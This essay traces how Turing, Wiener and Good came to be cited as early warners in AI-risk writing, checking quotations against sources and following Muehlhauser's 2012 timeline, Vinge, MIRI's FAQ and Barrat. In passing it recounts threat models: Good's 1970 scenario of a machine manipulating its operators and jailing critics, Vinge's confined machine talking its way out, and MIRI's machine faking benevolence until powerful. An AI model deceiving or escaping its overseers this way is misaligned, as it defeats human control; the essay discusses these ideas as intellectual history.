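# The precursors cited in AI safety books and statements since 2014

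## What Turing, Wiener and Good wrote, and what would count as influence

A precursor list is a passage in writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) that names earlier thinkers as the first to raise a current concern. Such lists have been common since 2014 in books, open letters and commentary arguing that machines more capable than people could escape human control. The usual names are Alan Turing (1912–1954), the English mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer; Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines; and I. J. Good (1916–2009), a statistician who broke codes with Turing during the Second World War.

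The claim is that Turing, Wiener and Good warned us about this decades ago, though real examples often name only one or two of them. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London, traced the idea of artificial superintelligence back "at least" to Good in 1965 and to a warning by Turing in 1951. Anyone can check how old the idea is by reading those texts. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* goes further, claiming that Wiener's concerns "have no doubt influenced those being voiced by his successors in the field today". To check that influence, one has to know who read Wiener, when they read him, and what they already believed, and the article covers none of this.

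The two claims are easy to confuse because people cite the same names for both. An idea that Turing held in 1951 can hardly be a fad and is more respectable for its age, but the people who hold it today may have got it from somewhere else. A proximate influence is a person, text or group that demonstrably led an author to a concern. A retrospective canon is a set of earlier texts that people honour as founding works once the later work exists, whether or not those texts shaped it.

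The old texts themselves are odder than the quotations suggest.

### Butler's machines and Turing's two broadcasts

Turing and Wiener both referred to an earlier English writer, Samuel Butler. In 1863 Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*. He applied the theory of evolution to machinery, arguing that machines improve much faster than animals do, that people already spend their lives tending them, and that they will in time be the dominant form of life. He proposed destroying them all. Two years later he wrote to the same paper, arguing instead that machines are extensions of the human body and raise our powers. He developed the idea of machine dominance most fully in three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in an imaginary country that got rid of its machines after a learned man argued that they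 would one day rule. Because *Erewhon* is a satire and Butler had argued both sides, people who cite his warning can't be sure how seriously he meant it.

Turing's better-known passage comes from *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated on 3 July. It was the second in a series on automatic calculating machines, and the other speakers were computer builders and mathematicians such as Max Newman and Maurice Wilkes. No recording survives, but Turing's typescript, with handwritten annotations, is in the archive of King's College, Cambridge.

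Turing spent most of the talk arguing that calling a digital computer a brain is "not altogether unreasonable". He began with universality. A digital computer with the right program can imitate any other calculating machine, so if any machine deserves to be called a brain, a digital computer can too. According to The Aperiodical's *I've re-recorded Alan Turing's "Can Computers Think?" radio broadcasts* (2018), he then discussed originality and free will, predicted that by the end of the century nobody would be able to tell a computer's answers to questions from a human's, and compared future programming to teaching.

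Turing discussed the consequences for humanity only briefly. He told his listeners that if a machine can think, it might think better than we do. Even if we kept it in its place by cutting the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He saw a similar danger and humiliation in the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us. Hardly anyone disputes that this could happen in principle, he said, but nobody worries about it because we have lived with these animals for ages without their getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote".

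The version Wilks printed omits the pig and the rat, the phrase "if it comes at all", and the thousand years. It jumps from the humbling of the species to the words "This new danger", then joins those words to the end of a sentence Turing wrote two sentences later, with no mark of omission. The cuts make Turing sound alarmed about the near future.

The other text, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), was broadcast on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme made in the BBC's Manchester studio. A guest spoke and a panel replied. Regular panellists included Newman, the philosopher Michael Polanyi and Peter Hilton, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war. Turing argued against the common claim that you cannot make a machine think for you. He conceded that, by Kurt Gödel's theorem, any given machine will fail to answer some questions that a mathematician might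 answer. But mathematicians make mistakes, and he thought they had to in order to find new methods. A machine that imitated a mind would also have to make mistakes and learn from them.

Turing described how to educate a machine. It would start out fairly simple, and a schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would teach it, using one key for pleasure and another for pain. The machine would keep an indexed record of everything said to it and every move it had made, so that it could look up what happened the last time it faced a similar choice. A tape of random digits would keep experience from wholly fixing its behaviour.

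Turing discussed the consequences only in the last paragraph, and did so "for the sake of argument". He expected great opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs, but thought they would probably be wrong to worry, as they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. Once machine thinking had started, he wrote, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers"; machines would not die, and could sharpen their wits on one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he concluded, citing *Erewhon* in the same sentence.

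Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments posted on the web forum Less Wrong, quoted this ending as evidence that Turing foresaw a rapid machine takeover. Unlike Wilks, Muehlhauser marked his cuts, but he cut the reference to Butler and started the quotation after Turing's remark about worried intellectuals. Readers therefore see the forecast without any sign that Turing might have been writing playfully.

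### Was Turing warning or joking?

Turing scholars disagree about how seriously to take these passages. Jack Copeland, who edited the main collection of Turing's writings, dismissed them in 2004, writing, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." Diane Proudfoot wrote in 2015 that Turing "poked fun at the fear of out-of-control AI", although she granted that the humour had a serious edge and that he seemed almost to welcome the humbling.

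*Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, makes the fullest case against a literal reading. Newspapers in the late 1940s predicted that electronic brains would turn people into "degenerate serfs" or solve philosophy. According to the post, Turing mocked both camps. On this reading, he was teasing the enthusiasts when he told the press that a machine's sonnet would be better appreciated by another machine, and the alarmists when he imagined undying machines chatting to sharpen their wits, and he named Butler's satire to let listeners in on the joke. The post adds that Turing called the prospect "remote", and that it still is.

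The post treats two broadcasts as one. It says Turing signalled irony by citing *Erewhon* and then added the line about the pig and the rat, but he cited *Erewhon* in the Manchester programme and mentioned the pig and the rat in the other talk. The post also ends its quotation at "remote", omitting "but not astronomically remote". Wilks and the blogger each trimmed that sentence to fit their own view of Turing, but in opposite directions.

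Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, thinks Turing was joking in the broadcasts but also making a serious point. He reads them as satire of intellectuals who looked down on machines because they valued their own position. His best evidence is that Turing described the same attitude elsewhere. One objection to intelligent machines that Turing listed in a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory was that people are unwilling to admit mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, and he remarked that intellectuals have more to lose. In 1950 he made fun of this attitude as the "Heads in the Sand" objection, that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope they can't. He thought such objections purely emotional and hardly worth refuting. Gonçalves concludes that Turing believed in the machines he described and rather looked forward to them, because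 they would make intellectual work mechanical and spread power more widely.

Turing's friend Robin Gandy said that Turing wrote his most famous paper on machine intelligence, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), as "propaganda", to get people to take seriously what computers could do. Gandy remembered him giggling over parts of it as he read them aloud. Turing could have found the paper funny and still believed it. Denis Williams, a contemporary at King's, recalled that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled".

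There are several reasons to take Turing's words at face value. He made the same point year after year, in a technical report and a philosophy journal as well as on the radio, and he put a rough date on it. He explained why machines differ from pigs, which would be odd if the whole passage were a joke. The words "danger" and "anxiety" are also his own. There is therefore a fairly good case for reading the passages as a forecast that machines might well surpass us and that control would then pass to them. "Warned" is harder to justify, because someone who warns normally asks others to do something, and Turing asked for nothing. He mentioned his one safeguard, the power switch, to show that we would feel humbled even if it worked.

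### Wiener's literal-minded machines, and Samuel's reply

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) was adapted from a lecture Wiener gave to a committee on science and human welfare on 27 December 1959, at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. *Science* printed it the following May. Wiener started from a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, so a machine must always stay under its maker's control. He complained that people had used this belief to dismiss Butler's prediction that machines would take over. Wiener brought up Butler several times without any sign of joking, which rather weakens the argument that a mention of Butler's *Erewhon* marks a joke.

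Wiener's answer had two parts. The first was that machines had begun to learn. IBM had a checkers (draughts) program that reviewed its past games, adjusted the weight it gave to different features of the board, and could beat the person who had programmed it after ten to twenty hours of play. Wiener took this to mean that the program had escaped its maker's fully effective control. The second was that people can perhaps understand any machine eventually, but may do so too late, like a driver who works out what the car is doing after it has hit the wall. He stressed that this applies "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence".

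Wiener wrote that a learning machine could train for push-button war only on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible may bankrupt its owner with unsold stock. He also cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death at work. Wiener compared machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient, though complete cleverness and complete obedience are incompatible.

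Later writers, Stuart Russell above all, quote Wiener's advice that people should make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Wiener's full sentence limits this advice to machines that we cannot efficiently interfere with once we have started them, because they act too fast and too irrevocably for us to step in. If the condition is left out, the advice becomes a general rule that one must get the goal right. Wiener's version leaves open the option of keeping machines slow enough, or stoppable enough, for people to correct a bad goal. He named the mismatch of speed between people and machines as one of the chief causes of the danger.

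Wiener also expected that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was better than the machine. His bottle factory example requires only a machine that takes its instructions literally, not one with superhuman intellect. A list that names him with Turing and Good as men who foresaw superintelligence therefore credits him with a view he didn't argue for in this article. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he agreed that computers might get the upper hand if people weren't realistic, and then called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

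Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer whom the checkers program could beat, published a refutation of Wiener's article in *Science* on 16 September 1960, a little over four months after it appeared. Freethink quotes from the refutation and presents Samuel as the voice of the industry. Samuel wrote that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", according to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He denied that a machine has a will, and argued that any intentions it seems to show are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones it derives from these by the programmer's rules. In his view, to think otherwise is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion too.

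Samuel's argument only partly answers Wiener. Wiener's examples require only a machine that follows instructions to a result nobody wanted, and this could happen through what Samuel called "subsidiary" intentions. Still, Samuel knew the program better than anyone, and he didn't think it had escaped his control. His view didn't soften later. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In Samuel (1981), comments drafted for a mathematician who had sent him some of Wiener's work to review, he wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified. An author who quotes Wiener to show that the experts of 1960 were worried ought to mention that Samuel, the expert on Wiener's main example, was not worried.

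### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good argued, as Wiener had not, that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. He had talked with Turing about intelligent machines and automatic chess players at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. By the time he published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he was attached to Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. The paper appeared in a yearbook, *Advances in Computers*. According to its table of contents, only about four of its fifty-odd pages are about ultraintelligent machines and their value. Most of the paper presents a theory of how groups of neurons might store meaning. Good developed this theory from the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

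Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than people can. It could presumably design machines better than itself, and those could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and held that it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough" to tell people how to control it.

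Good also answered people who doubted that anyone would build such a machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man, since people can make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomic, but he thought it fairly probable that if somebody could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

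People who quote Good tend to leave out two things, as the documentary maker James Barrat pointed out in *Our Final Invention* (2013), his book on AI risk. One is his condition that the machine be docile. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, ends the quotation at "need ever make" with a full stop. Bostrom kept the condition in *Superintelligence*, as the extract on Bookmate shows. The condition is strange because Good supposed that the machine would have to tell people how to control it, which assumes it is already obedient enough to answer honestly.

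The other omission is the paper's first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good expected social problems, and in a 1962 chapter he had named some, such as overpopulation once machines had ended disease and unemployment once cheap robots did the work. But he thought the machines might solve these problems too. As a whole, the 1965 paper argues for building the machine soon and raises a worry about control in a subordinate clause. Quoting only the middle can make Good seem to predict either disaster or paradise.

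Late in life Good seems to have changed his mind, but the evidence comes from a single document. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from Barrat's book, describes it. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which nobody read out at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant of many years, later gave Barrat a copy. Writing in the third person, Good recalled the opening sentence about survival, attributed it to the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people are lemmings.

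Barrat gets some details wrong. He has Turing working at the National Physical Laboratory when he was arrested in 1952, but Turing had been at Manchester since 1948. Here, though, Barrat quotes a document and explains how he got it, and Pendleton remembered the change of mind before she found the paper, so there's no good reason to doubt his account. A reprint from the 1965 paper, issued in 2005 by Good's own university, Virginia Tech, still opens with survival, but it only repeats what Good wrote in 1965.

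Good's reversal complicates any list that includes him. In 1965 he thought that we needed the machine to survive. He recorded his later fear of extinction in an unread biography, and few people can have known of it before Barrat's book. An author who cites the 1965 paper as an early warning is crediting it with a fear that Good, as far as anyone can show, developed decades later.

### Four tests of influence

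It is easy to find old texts that resemble new worries. A Less Wrong reader who posted *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* was "struck by the strong overlap" between Wiener's article and what people on that forum had been saying about AI risk, but those discussions were already under way when he noticed the likeness. Showing influence takes more than showing resemblance. One can ask whether the later author read the text before forming the view, says that it mattered, borrowed specific terms or arguments from it, and would probably not have formed the view without it.

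A text can only have influenced people who were able to read it, so dates and access can rule out influence completely. Wiener's *The Machine Age* (1949), an essay for the *New York Times*, contains much of what he would say in 1960, including the monkey's paw. The newspaper never ran it, and it sat in the archives at MIT, where he taught, until an independent scholar came across it in December 2012. It cannot have shaped anything in the decades between. Turing's Manchester talk is a milder case. The journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed it in 1996, in a series for documents that were not readily available.

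An author's own account is good evidence of influence. Good told an interviewer in 1996 that he came to write his paper after delving into artificial neural networks, and that should count for more than a guess based on his chess games with Turing. Such accounts still call for some caution, because people forget, and they may find it more impressive to credit a dead genius than a conversation with a friend or an argument on a mailing list. The wording also matters. "Turing said this in 1951" only dates the idea. A statement like "Turing persuaded me" would be testimony of influence, but such statements are much rarer.

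Only specific borrowing counts as influence, because the general fear of machines was already widespread. Before Good's paper appeared, Burck (1964) opened *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature in *Fortune*, with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science fiction, as examples of a dread that had always haunted the human race. A modern author may therefore fear that machines will take over without having been influenced by Turing, Wiener or Good. But one who uses the phrase "intelligence explosion", or argues step by step from machines that design machines, has been influenced by Good, even if the phrase came through someone else's book.

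Whether the view depended on the text is the hardest thing to establish and matters most for a claim about causes. Turing's debt to Butler shows why. Turing cited *Erewhon* himself, and Gonçalves also finds Butler's picture of machines as a rival species in the 1948 report, so Turing evidently knew the book and used it. But his belief that machines would think came from mathematical logic and from his ideas about how a machine could learn. Without Butler, he would very probably still have expected machines to outstrip us. For the modern authors, the useful evidence will mostly be letters, interviews, acknowledgements, early drafts, and whether they first said they were worried before or after they first mentioned Turing, Wiener or Good.

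## How the three names came to be listed together before 2014

Good was the first of the three to be mentioned regularly in modern writing about superhuman machines. This was probably because of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction.

### Vinge's two forerunners

Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He wrote the paper for a March 1993 symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter. He used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which our models of the world stop working, because minds greater than ours drive progress and build still greater minds, faster each time.

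Vinge named two people who had anticipated part of his idea. One was John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician and computer pioneer. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technical progress speeding up towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge noted the shared word but doubted that it meant the same thing, since von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress rather than superhuman minds.

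The other was Good, whose 1965 passage on the ultraintelligent machine Vinge quoted, including the condition that it be docile. Vinge wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but complained that he "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that such a machine would not be our tool any more than we are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Vinge therefore credited Good with the mechanism and specifically not with the warning. Anyone who found Good through Vinge's essay and now cites him as an early alarmist contradicts Vinge's reading of him. Later in the essay, Vinge described the engineer Eric Drexler's plan to keep superhuman machines behind rules or physical barriers as Good's machine "with a dose of caution". He didn't expect the plan to work, because a confined machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them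 "helpful advice" that led to its release. Vinge's objection to Drexler is also a fair objection to Good, who relied on the machine itself to tell us how to control it.

It is hard to tell how much Vinge owed to Good. He clearly remembered hearing, sometime in the 1960s, about Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He couldn't find where Good had published it, so in his bibliography he asked for help instead of giving a reference. Vinge had therefore known something of Good's thinking for decades, but this doesn't show that Good led him to his view. He had been publishing stories since 1966 that he counted among the early signs of the idea, and he did not say whether he had read Good's paper before he wrote them.

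Neither the essay nor its list of sources mentions Turing or Wiener. Apart from Good and von Neumann, the people Vinge credited with seeing the change early were mostly science fiction writers.

### Dyson's book and Yudkowsky's use of Good

George Dyson, a historian of technology, took the title of *Darwin among the Machines* (1997) from Butler's letter. The book runs from Thomas Hobbes and Butler to the first electronic computers, and includes Turing, Wiener and Good. Dyson argues that machines and their networks are evolving towards an intelligence of their own.

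Dyson had included all three names in one book by 1997, but among many others. He was telling the history of an idea, with at least as much wonder as alarm, and didn't single out the three as evidence that machines will escape our control. A reader could have compiled a list of precursors from his book, but would have had to choose the names.

The Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which became MIRI in 2013, used Good's work for a narrower purpose. In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky cited Good for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI gets better at making itself better. Yudkowsky was crediting Good with having the idea first, which doesn't tell us where Yudkowsky himself got it. A reader who commented on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a longer history that Muehlhauser posted in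 the same series as his timeline, treated it as known that Yudkowsky had encountered the Singularity in Vinge's story *True Names*.

### Muehlhauser's timeline

Luke Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute when he posted his timeline on Less Wrong on 31 March 2012. He said at the top that he wanted significant new ideas and arguments about AI as a possible catastrophe, up to 1993. He left out texts that dealt only with whether AI is possible, giving Turing's 1950 paper as an example, and texts that only tried to predict when it would arrive. He also warned that the ideas had not come all at once to "a Few Great Men", but had changed gradually as they passed from person to person.

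He ended up with thirteen dated entries.

| Date | Author and work | Idea credited |
|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler, "Darwin among the Machines" | Machines will replace us as the dominant agents, so we should destroy them |
| 1921 | Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.* (play) | Robots wipe out humanity |
| 1947 | Jack Williamson, *With Folded Hands* (novelette) | Machines told to protect people interfere with everything they do |
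| 1948–49 | John von Neumann, lectures | Above a certain complexity, automata can build more complex automata |
| 1951 | Turing, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* | Machines may take control soon after they start to think |
| 1959 | Good, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* | Intelligence explosion; machines need the aim of serving people |
| 1966 | D. F. Jones, *Colossus* (novel), and an argument by Cade | An arms race leads to rule by machine |
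| 1970 | Good, *Some future social repercussions of computers* | Cutting the power may not work; an association should study the matter |
| 1974 | Julius Lukasiewicz, *The Ignorance Explosion* | We can't predict much of what follows superintelligence |
| 1977 | Thomas J. Ryan, *The Adolescence of P-1* (novel) | A program spreads through networks, improves itself and fakes its death |
| 1982 | Good | Perhaps build the machine first, then ask it to solve ethics |
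| 1988 | Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* | AI threatens us, but we may need it against other dangers |
| 1993 | Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity* | We can't keep a superintelligence locked up |

Good has three entries in Muehlhauser's timeline, and nobody else has more than one. Wiener appears in neither the timeline nor its references. But within half an hour of posting it, Muehlhauser added a comment quoting a 1974 article by Versenyi, *Can robots be moral?*, which discusses Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves as the "slave paradox". Muehlhauser put Wiener's first name in square brackets for readers who might not recognise the surname, but didn't add him to the timeline.

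The rule may explain this, since Muehlhauser was dating first appearances and had already traced the danger of machines that follow orders too literally to Williamson's 1947 story, thirteen years before Wiener's article in *Science*. But Wiener's point that machines may act too fast for us to correct them looks like a new argument about catastrophe, and no entry in the table covers it. More likely, Muehlhauser knew Wiener's work only second-hand, through Versenyi.

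Muehlhauser was also reading the old texts through ideas he already had. His headings use terms such as "perverse instantiation", "singleton" and "treacherous turn", which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom coined long after those texts were written, and he cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as forthcoming. Searching old texts for whatever resembles current theory sometimes leads to overstating the resemblance. In a comment that May, Muehlhauser suggested that von Neumann may have been the first to talk explicitly about machines creating machines more intelligent than themselves. But the lecture he quoted is about "complication", roughly how complex an automaton has to be to reproduce itself, and the passage does not mention intelligence.

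Good's writings from 1959 and 1970 are better evidence than his paper that is usually quoted. In 1959 he wrote that once machines design better machines, the result could be utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people. In 1970 he took up the idea of cutting the power, which Turing had mentioned on the radio, and thought it would be harder than it sounds. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who weren't afraid of losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, have its critics ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and if necessary have them jailed or executed. Good concluded that we should watch the machines' motivation, as we should with politicians. He hoped people would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980 and called for an association to do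 so.

These passages show that Good raised extinction as a possibility four decades before he said he expected it, which is not clear from his 1965 paper and the unread biography of 1998 alone. Either the 1959 or the 1970 passage would be a better source for presenting him as someone who warned early, but hardly anyone cites them.

Muehlhauser didn't say how he had found all this. He credited his "various research and editing assistants" with most of the work but named no earlier history or list that they had followed, so we can't use his account to trace the table back to Vinge, Dyson or anyone else.

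Muehlhauser, who headed the Institute, was much more open about what the texts had done for him. Wei Dai, a regular on the forum, doubted that the post was worth Muehlhauser's time, since knowing who first had an idea doesn't help anyone decide what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that history could reduce hero worship and help people judge how often others reach the same conclusions independently. He had also seen a remote chance of finding a good idea he hadn't met elsewhere, but after he or his assistants had read a century of precursors, he reported that "This did not turn out to be the case".

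Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that the post could at least signal to casual readers that publications on the subject went back many decades. Old names could serve that purpose even if no one had learned from them. A commenter on Muehlhauser's longer history was blunter, asking him to call Vinge a "professor of computer science" as well as a novelist because people dismiss AI risk as science fiction.

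The best criticism came from a reader called Dmytry, who thought the set was cherry-picked because it left out everyone who disagreed. Muehlhauser asked for the name of anyone who had criticised these ideas before 1993, and nobody offered one. Arthur Samuel would have been a good answer. He attacked Wiener's fears in *Science* in 1960, though he was arguing about whether machines escape their makers' control, not about an intelligence explosion. His absence is not surprising, since the timeline also left out Wiener, whose main critic he was.

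The list soon began to change. pedrochaves condensed Muehlhauser's series into a short wiki article, *History of AI Risk Thought*, on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers. Others have since edited the article. It still omits Wiener, but it now includes Turing for his 1950 prediction that machines would hold conversations like ours, which comes from the paper Muehlhauser had ruled out. The article also describes Good's work as based on von Neumann's speculations. Muehlhauser had called those speculations a "precursor idea", meaning that they were similar and came earlier, and he offered no evidence that Good had used them.

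### A parenthesis that grew

A chapter by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, also of the Singularity Institute, has a different kind of list. The number of names grew over several versions of the chapter.

*The Intelligence Explosion*, a January 2011 abstract by Salamon and Bostrom, described a chain of events from human-level AI to systems far beyond us. It credited Good with the term "intelligence explosion", and its opening named no other forerunner. Muehlhauser later replaced Bostrom as co-author and posted parts of the new draft, *Intelligence Explosion*, on Less Wrong for comment. In it, he and Salamon asked how likely such an explosion is and what we should do about it, and listed in a parenthesis people who had discussed these questions before: Turing (1950), Good (1965), von Neumann (1966), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), Vinge (1993), Bostrom (2003), Yudkowsky (2008) and the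 philosopher David Chalmers.

The finished chapter has a longer list. It includes more than one text each by Turing and Good, adds Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, keeps Yudkowsky, and drops Bostrom's 2003 paper. Neither list includes Wiener.

On the day he posted the timeline, Muehlhauser also posted *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, which linked to a preprint of the chapter. The only text by Turing that the preprint cited was the 1950 paper, which the timeline excluded because it dealt only with whether AI is possible. This is odd, since the two projects overlapped, and it is hard to see how the paper discusses what to do about an intelligence explosion. Perhaps Muehlhauser and Salamon chose it because it was Turing's most famous work. The 1951 talk, which does fit, was added later.

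The historical claim in the parenthesis is modest and mostly true. Salamon and Muehlhauser wrote only that others had discussed the questions before, and they listed their own colleague alongside Turing. A reader could see from the list that much of the recent discussion came from a small circle with their institute near its centre. The shorter lists that became common after 2014 don't show this. Cutting such a list down to Turing and Good introduces nothing false, but it makes the worry look older, more eminent and less like the work of one group.

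The same people did not always cite all three names. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, another 2012 text, by Muehlhauser and Helm, cites only Good for the intelligence explosion. It argues that it is very hard to specify what we want a powerful machine to do, and that argument required a reference for the mechanism but no history of the idea.

### How Good's sentence lost its ending

Good's best-known sentence gets shorter over the course of these texts. In the 1965 original, his remark about the last invention depends on the machine being docile. Just before that sentence he referred to three of his own earlier papers, and just after it he remarked that people seldom made the point outside science fiction.

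Vinge kept Good's condition but left out his remark about science fiction, although Vinge wrote science fiction himself. He also left out the references to three earlier papers. A later book reprint of his essay, *Technological Singularity*, marks where the references stood, but the 1993 text does not. One of the three may well have been Good's 1959 paper, which warned about extermination. Readers who knew Good only through quotation had no pointer to it.

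Vinge also added, after an ellipsis, a sentence from elsewhere in the paper in which Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century. In 1993, that prediction could still have come true.

MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes Good without his forecast or his condition. MIRI has published the FAQ in more than one layout, and the quotation ends at "need ever make" in each. Good's forecast had already failed by the time the FAQ appeared. Omitting it makes him look more far-sighted, but there is no evidence that anyone removed it for that reason, and a reader who only wants to know how an intelligence explosion would work doesn't need the date.

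The missing condition matters more, because the FAQ is mainly about control. MIRI argues there that rules and barriers are nearly certain to fail against a superintelligence, because it would be a better designer than the humans who made them. It also warns that a machine with the wrong goals might fake benevolence until it is powerful. On that view, Good's docile machine is the one we shouldn't trust. Readers of the shortened quotation could still see the danger, but not that Good had thought about control at all, or that he had made a suggestion MIRI would have rejected. They could have found the full sentence in Vinge's essay, the first item MIRI recommends after the passage.

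Muehlhauser wrote the FAQ and announced it on Less Wrong as the *Singularity FAQ*, thanking "Carl and Anna" for help with early drafts. Readers gave detailed comments, down to word choice and spelling, but none mentioned the quotation from Good, if it was already there. One reader pointed out that the FAQ defined the singularity as the intelligence explosion but then listed predictions by people such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who meant something quite different by the word. Muehlhauser agreed and fixed it. Because "singularity" had too many meanings by then and Good's "intelligence explosion" had only one, it was natural for the Institute to move his term into the title. Good's prominence probably comes partly from this need for a clear term, which neither Turing nor Wiener had supplied.

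Chalmers had made a similar choice in his 2010 paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, which opens with Good's argument and ends the quotation at the same words as the FAQ. He then sets out the argument in numbered premises so that philosophers can attack each one separately. The FAQ recommends the paper, so Muehlhauser may have taken the shortened quotation from it, but there is no proof that he did. A commenter under the timeline thought the paper notable, like the film *The Terminator*, for bringing old ideas to a broader public. Those ideas were mainly Good's. Chalmers credits Vinge with the word "singularity" and Solomonoff with the related argument that faster computers will design even faster ones, but he does not use Wiener in setting up the argument.

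### Cambridge and Barrat

Good's name reached newspaper readers at the end of 2012, when the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, were setting up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The university announced the centre that November in an article called *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, whose title adapts Good's phrase. The article opens with his 1965 paper and describes him as a Cambridge-trained mathematician, a Bletchley Park codebreaker and a friend of Turing's. It also mentions that Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine.

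Good was an obvious person for a university to name at the top of an announcement of a new centre, because he had studied there, had a memorable phrase, and was connected to Turing. His place in the announcement is therefore not evidence that he brought the founders to the subject.

Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) also takes its title from Good's phrase, and Barrat did more than anyone else to find out what Good came to believe. His book treats its sources quite differently from the short lists that followed. It gives a long portrait of Good and presents Turing largely as Good's friend and wartime colleague. Much of the rest comes from interviews with living people, including Yudkowsky and Vinge. Barrat has said that he first became worried after a conversation with the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, whom he interviewed for a film around 2000. He came to Good later, through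 his research, so in the terms used here Clarke was the proximate influence and Good the precursor.

### Who first joined Turing, Wiener and Good?

Nobody can name the person who first listed the three together. Dyson had mentioned all three in one book by 1997, and an earlier history of computing could easily have done the same. But mentioning three men in a history is different from listing them as people who warned us.

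Turing and Good are easy to connect. They had worked together and talked about thinking machines, so anyone who looked into Good's life would soon come across Turing. By the spring of 2012, Muehlhauser had named both men in his timeline and in his chapter with Salamon, each time to show that concern about superhuman machines had a history.

Only Wiener's inclusion needs explaining, because he didn't belong to the Bletchley circle and his 1960 examples didn't require a machine smarter than a person. Authors looking for a forerunner of the intelligence explosion had little use for him, which is probably why Vinge, the Institute's FAQ and the Muehlhauser lists all left him out. He fits only if one defines the danger more broadly, as machines that pursue a purpose we didn't really intend. Someone therefore had to adopt that broader definition before the three names could be listed together. Stuart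 Russell most plausibly did this, and his textbook with Peter Norvig already covered such risks before 2014.

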